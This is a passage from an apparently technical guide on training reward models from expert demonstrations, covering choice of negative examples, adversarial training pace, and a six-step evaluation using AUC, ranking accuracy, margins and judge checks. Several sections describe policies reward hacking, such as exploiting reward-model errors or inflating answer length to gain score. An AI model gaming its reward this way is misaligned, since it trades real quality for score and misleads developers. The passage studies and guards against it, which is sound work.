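Filtering by loss could help for a reason other than capacity. In the egg example with an SFT generator, a good reward model scores six minutes 3.8 higher than ten. When the expert recommends six and the generator ten, the loss is 0.02. When the expert recommends ten and the generator six, the loss is 3.8, so dropping the highest-loss pairs removes the ones that would penalise good advice. Testing a larger reward model would help distinguish the two explanations. If capacity is the problem, fewer pairs should be too difficult for the larger model, but the reversed pairs would still have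 a high loss.

The same filter can do harm if the reward model relies on a source cue. For the generator with gaps of 3 on the cue and 1 on quality, a reward model that has learned only the cue has its highest losses on the 1.7% of pairs in which the negative has more of the cue than the demonstration. Dropping these pairs would leave a dataset in which the cue always identifies the expert. Similarly, in the table of three egg answers, filtering by loss would remove the ten-minute answer first, while filtering by quality gap would remove the reworded expert advice.

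*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes keeping difficult pairs but training the policy on them with a supervised fine-tuning loss instead of a preference loss. A developer with demonstrations could likewise fine-tune the policy on the expert's answer from each difficult pair. That wouldn't train a separate reward model, which needs a worse answer for comparison.

### Adversarial training sets its own pace

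When the current policy supplies the negatives, they become harder as it improves, without anyone sorting them by difficulty. Whoever designs a fixed curriculum has to guess in advance what the policy will be able to do at each stage.

Harder negatives are more useful only if the policy loses source cues faster than it closes the quality gap. Suppose that in each round it closes half of the remaining cue gap but only a tenth of the remaining quality gap, perhaps because it can change its layout more easily than its knowledge:

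| Rounds completed | Cue gap | Quality gap | AUC | New reward's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The pace also depends on how often developers update the classifier. If the classifier learns too quickly, the policy may get almost no reward for improving. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), adding one point to the logit raises the reward by roughly D. That is about 0.5 when the classifier does no better than chance, but only 0.01 when it gives the policy's answer a 1% chance of being the expert's. Ye and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the lower scores they saw after skipping the policy's initial fine-tuning.

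If the developer refits the classifier too rarely, the policy can overshoot the expert. Suppose the cue gap starts at 3 and each policy step reduces it by a fifth of its size at the last refit. Refitting after every step leaves a gap of 0.32 after ten steps. Refitting after every five steps closes the gap exactly at step five, but waiting ten steps takes the gap to −3, which puts the policy as far beyond the expert as it was short of it at the start. If the developer waits more than ten steps between refits, each swing is larger than the last. The policy overshot in a similar way with PARED's frozen classifier, and its answers became far longer than the expert's.

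Wu and colleagues slowed the classifier's training in their music experiment to keep it from overpowering the policy. They updated it once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps, and after that only when the policy's recent reward was high enough. They also smoothed the classifier's training labels to reduce overfitting.

R-AIRL uses a very different pace, with 250 warm-up steps followed by three reward-model updates for each policy update. Neither experiment shows which pace is better. Wu and colleagues' ablation removes the adversarial reward and doesn't vary how often the classifier is updated.

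Developers may also want to keep some easy negatives once harder ones are available. RARO's policy became less accurate when the critic no longer trained on past answers.

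## How can one tell whether the negatives are too easy or too hard?

The AUC between expert and generator can't answer this alone, since a good reward and a poor one both had an AUC of 0.67 in the two-feature example. To tell such rewards apart, a developer needs some judged answers. A few hundred comparisons are enough for a useful test, which has six steps:

1. Measure the AUC between expert and generator on prompts held out from training.
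2. Train another classifier on length and format alone, and see how close its AUC comes.
3. Check whether the reward model correctly ranks pairs of answers written by the policy.
4. Test the reward model on a generator that supplied none of its training negatives.
5. Look at the spread of margins, and judge a sample of the pairs with the smallest ones for false negatives.
6. During optimisation, watch the length of the policy's answers and whether they begin to outscore the expert's.

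### Which answers to judge

A developer can check rankings by sampling two policy answers to each of 200 new prompts and asking a trusted judge which is better. The judge can also look for false negatives by comparing about 100 negatives from each generator with their demonstrations. The judge shouldn't know the scores or where each answer came from, and should be able to declare a tie.

The prompts should cover the tasks the policy will face. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the true reward, optimised policies for the other nine, and measured the fraction of the possible improvement each policy achieved. For best-of-N on mathematics, this fraction had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts,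 but only 0.24 with its accuracy on coding prompts.

Which pairs were most informative also depended on how the reward was used. For best-of-N, they were pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, they were pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include some pairs in which both answers are decent.

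### How much length and format explain

The classifier in step 2 sees only features such as the number of tokens, headings, list items and question marks, and whether the answer breaks off mid-sentence. Its AUC is hard to compare directly with the reward model's, because AUCs bunch up near 1. If scores are normally distributed, the share of the squared distance between the two sources that these features explain is

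(Φ⁻¹(AUC from length and format) / Φ⁻¹(AUC of the reward model))²,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into standard deviations. AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 look almost the same, but the share is 78%, not 99%. If the remaining 22% were all quality, and independent of length and format, the reward's correlation with quality would be √0.22, or 0.47. That is an upper limit, because the remainder may also contain cues that the developer didn't think to measure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which a count of tokens and headings would miss.

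Longer answers may be better for some prompts, so a large share doesn't prove that the reward is bad. The judged pairs show whether the longer answers are better.

### Ranking answers by the same model

This step is the most important because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both compare answers from the same model. If scores and qualities are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the reward model ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The two rewards with an AUC of 0.67, whose correlations with quality were 0.95 and 0.32, would rank 90% and 60% of pairs correctly. With 200 pairs, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish them easily. An accuracy clearly below 50% would mean the reward ranks answers backwards, as Sun and van der Schaar's demonstration-based rewards did.

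Benchmarks for reward models offer some evidence that accuracy of this kind matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven other tests, in which each reward model chose among 16 answers from a single 8-billion-parameter policy.

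That figure doesn't apply to every benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and lower correlations for the two benchmarks it was compared with. The figure also doesn't apply to the AUC in step 1, which measures only how well the reward model recognises the expert.

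*RM-Bench* is closer to the problem of source cues. According to *RightDiff* (2026), it uses answers with planted errors and answers restyled to look more polished, so a reward model does well only if it scores substance above style. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on its hard chat pairs were associated with policies less biased towards long or heavily formatted answers. A developer can build similar pairs from the trusted set by adding an error and headings to one answer in each pair.

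It is less clear that the test answers have to come from the policy itself. Wen and colleagues tried test sets written entirely by one of four models, including the policy. For best-of-N, the policy's own answers predicted results worst of the four, with a rank correlation of 0.64, and the original mixed answers did best, with 0.75. For PPO, the policy's answers did best, with 0.65. But their reward models differed only in the amount of random label noise, which harms judgements of any model's answers. A developer whose reward model learned to recognise an expert has more reason to test on the policy's answers.

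### Why an accurate reward can still teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning also needs *reward variance*, which accuracy does not measure. This is the variance of the reward across the policy's answers to one prompt, and it equals half the average squared difference in reward between two such answers. Shrinking all the differences leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged, but lowers the variance and weakens the gradient.

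They prove that, with exact gradients and very small steps, raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained other reward models on pairs of the policy's answers, on pairs from a public dataset, or on a mix of both. They also built a reward with perfect accuracy and low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing the ranking of the answers.

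| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward improved true quality faster than the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

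After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only a few rewards, and the squeezed reward was designed to break the link with accuracy. The table is more useful for choosing training data, since it shows that the reward model trained on the dataset's answers did better on that dataset but worse at ranking the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models work poorly for training policies and tend to cause reward hacking.

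Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so developers have to put rewards on a common scale before comparing their variances. In the two-feature example, if they scale each reward to have variance 1 over an even mix of expert and generator answers, the variance among answers by one model is 1/(1 + L²/4), where L is the distance between the two sources. With gaps of 3 on the cue and 1 on quality, this is only 0.29, because most of the variation is between the expert and the generator. With gaps of 0.2 and 0.6, it is 0.91.

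High variance alone isn't enough. With gaps of 0.2 and 0.05, the scaled variance is 0.99, but the reward's correlation with quality is only 0.24. Razin and colleagues saw something similar with a public 2-billion-parameter reward model. It had the highest variance for every policy they tried and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers. Developers who will use the reward only for best-of-N can ignore variance, since a reward with perfect accuracy always picks the best candidate.

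### Testing on an unseen generator

Testing a reward model on a new generator can show whether it has learned the habits of the generator it was trained on. A reward trained with a cue gap of 3 and a quality gap of 1 has an AUC of 0.99 on its own generator, but only 0.59 on a new one with the same quality gap and no cue gap. A reward trained with a cue gap of 0.2 and a quality gap of 0.6 has an AUC of 0.75 on the same new generator, higher than the 0.67 on its own, because the new generator's quality gap is larger.

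A reward model can get a high AUC on a new generator just by detecting a habit that only the expert has. It also helps to test the reward model on a second unseen generator, one that the judge rates as equal to the expert. If the reward tracks quality, the AUC on this generator should be near 0.5, so an AUC of 0.9 would be a clear warning that the reward is tracking something else.

Research on preference data gives some reason to expect failures of this kind. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on a weaker model's labels and tested them on datasets with other prompts, writing styles and annotators. Even when they applied their own remedy, one strong model slightly beat the weaker model on the dataset used for training but scored 2.6 points below it on another dataset about helpfulness. But they changed the whole dataset, not just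 the generator.

How well a reward model works also depends on the policy it trains. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that all those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good policies. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. A reward model that passes these tests for one policy therefore needs to be tested again for each new policy.

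### Reading the margins

If most margins on held-out pairs are above 5, the negatives are probably too easy. If most are near zero, the negatives may be usefully hard or false, and only a judge can tell which. A developer should have the judge check both a random sample of pairs and the pairs with the smallest margins. The random sample estimates how common false negatives are overall, and the small-margin sample shows how common they are among the pairs that the loss weights most.

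False negatives also show up in how the reward model scores equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* tests this with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. For the egg prompt, a developer could write five versions of the six-minute advice and one that says ten minutes. If "6 minutes" scores further below "six minutes" than "ten minutes" scores below "6 minutes", the reward model has learned to give more weight to how the time is written than to whether it is right.

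### Watching the policy

A rising reward during optimisation shows only that the policy is getting better at scoring well on the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-N test. One of them, an ordinary pairwise model, gave the answers it chose higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but a separate reward model standing in for human preferences rated its answers lowest.

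Answer length is easy to measure and can give an early warning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable. A drop in the AUC between expert and policy can also be a warning. In the PARED run, it fell far below 0.5 while the answers got longer and worse. An AUC below 0.5 could also mean that the policy now writes better answers than the expert, so the judge should compare some of the high-scoring answers with the demonstrations.

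Developers can predict part of this drift before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and scored them with an old and a new reward model. Their forecast for a feature such as length is

change in the feature ≈ κ × average within-prompt covariance of the feature with the change in reward,

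where κ depends on the training set-up. Across 54 runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it agreed across six starting policies, and explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. These figures leave out two of the eight edited reward models, because length ran away and up to 48% of answers hit the limit.

A first reward model has no predecessor, so the developer would use the reward itself instead of the change in reward. If the reward's covariance with answer length is strongly positive, the policy's answers will probably get longer. The same method forecast the gap between the reward and stronger judges' verdicts. It ranked the edits almost perfectly for the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed. Developers therefore need to repeat the measurement during training.

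### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains three reward models on the same demonstrations. The first uses negatives from a small model, the second from an instruction-tuned base model and the third from the SFT model. The policy starts from the SFT model, and the expert's answers average 300 tokens. All the readings below are invented, and the median margins match the AUCs if scores are normally distributed.

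| Step and reading | Small | Base | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AUC, expert against generator | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2. AUC from length and format alone | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 2. Share of the separation they explain | 78% | 71% | 12% |
| 3. Policy pairs ranked correctly, out of 200 | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| 4. AUC, expert against a worse, unseen generator | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 5. Median margin | 10.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
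| 5. False negatives in the 50 smallest margins | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 5. False negatives in 50 random pairs | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 6. Mean length after 200 training steps, in tokens | 640 | 430 | 320 |
| 6. AUC, expert against trained policy | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The small model's negatives are too easy. The reward model identifies expert answers almost perfectly but ranks the policy's answers no better than chance, and the policy's answers are twice as long as the expert's. The base model's negatives have a milder form of the same problem.

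The SFT model is the best generator here, even though its reward model has the lowest AUC and about a fifth of its negatives are false. It leads the base model by nine points in step 3. All the reward models rank the same 200 pairs, so a comparison between two of them depends on the pairs where they disagree. If the SFT and base versions disagree on 60 pairs and the SFT version is right on 39, its lead is 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence but worth confirming with more pairs.

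Different results would change the verdict. If length and format alone gave an AUC of 0.70 for the SFT model, they would explain 81% of the separation, and its negatives would be harder than the base model's but no better. If 25 of the 50 random pairs were false negatives and the ranking accuracy fell to 52%, the SFT model would be too close to the expert, and the base model would be the better choice. For a developer who only wants best-of-N, the last two rows don't matter.

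### When the judge likes the expert's style

The test can fail if the judge rewards the same cues as the reward model. This is a particular risk when the judge is the expert or a closely related model. In the two-feature example, suppose the judge weights the cue and quality equally. The reward model trained on gaps of 3 and 1 and the one trained on gaps of 0.2 and 0.6 would then each agree with the judge on 85% of the policy's pairs. Their true accuracies are 60% and 90%, but collecting more judgements from this judge would not reveal the difference.

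Such a judge would also undercount false negatives, because it would rate the expert's answer above an equally good one written in another style. It would also rate the policy more favourably as the policy drifted towards the expert's habits during training.

Using a judge from another developer helps, but may not be enough. Wiliński and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge policies trained on GPT-5.1's demonstrations and presented each pair in both orders, but they warn that some of the measured gains may come from the judge's bias towards a certain style or length. Measuring similarity to a reference answer has the same weakness. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, scores the answers that reward models pick by how closely they resemble a counsellor's response, a measure it describes as surface-level. If the expert had written the reference, a reward model that only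 recognised the expert's style could score well.

Before trusting the judge, a developer can test it, for example by taking 50 answers whose facts someone has checked, rewriting the correct ones in a plain style, and planting an error in copies that keep the expert's style. If the judge often prefers a wrong "ten minutes" under a neat heading to a correct "six minutes" in plain text, it can't be used to choose a generator. For factual prompts like this one, the developer can ask someone who knows the subject to check only the facts. Where quality is partly a matter of style, as in poetry, no such check exists, and the developer needs several judges with different tastes.
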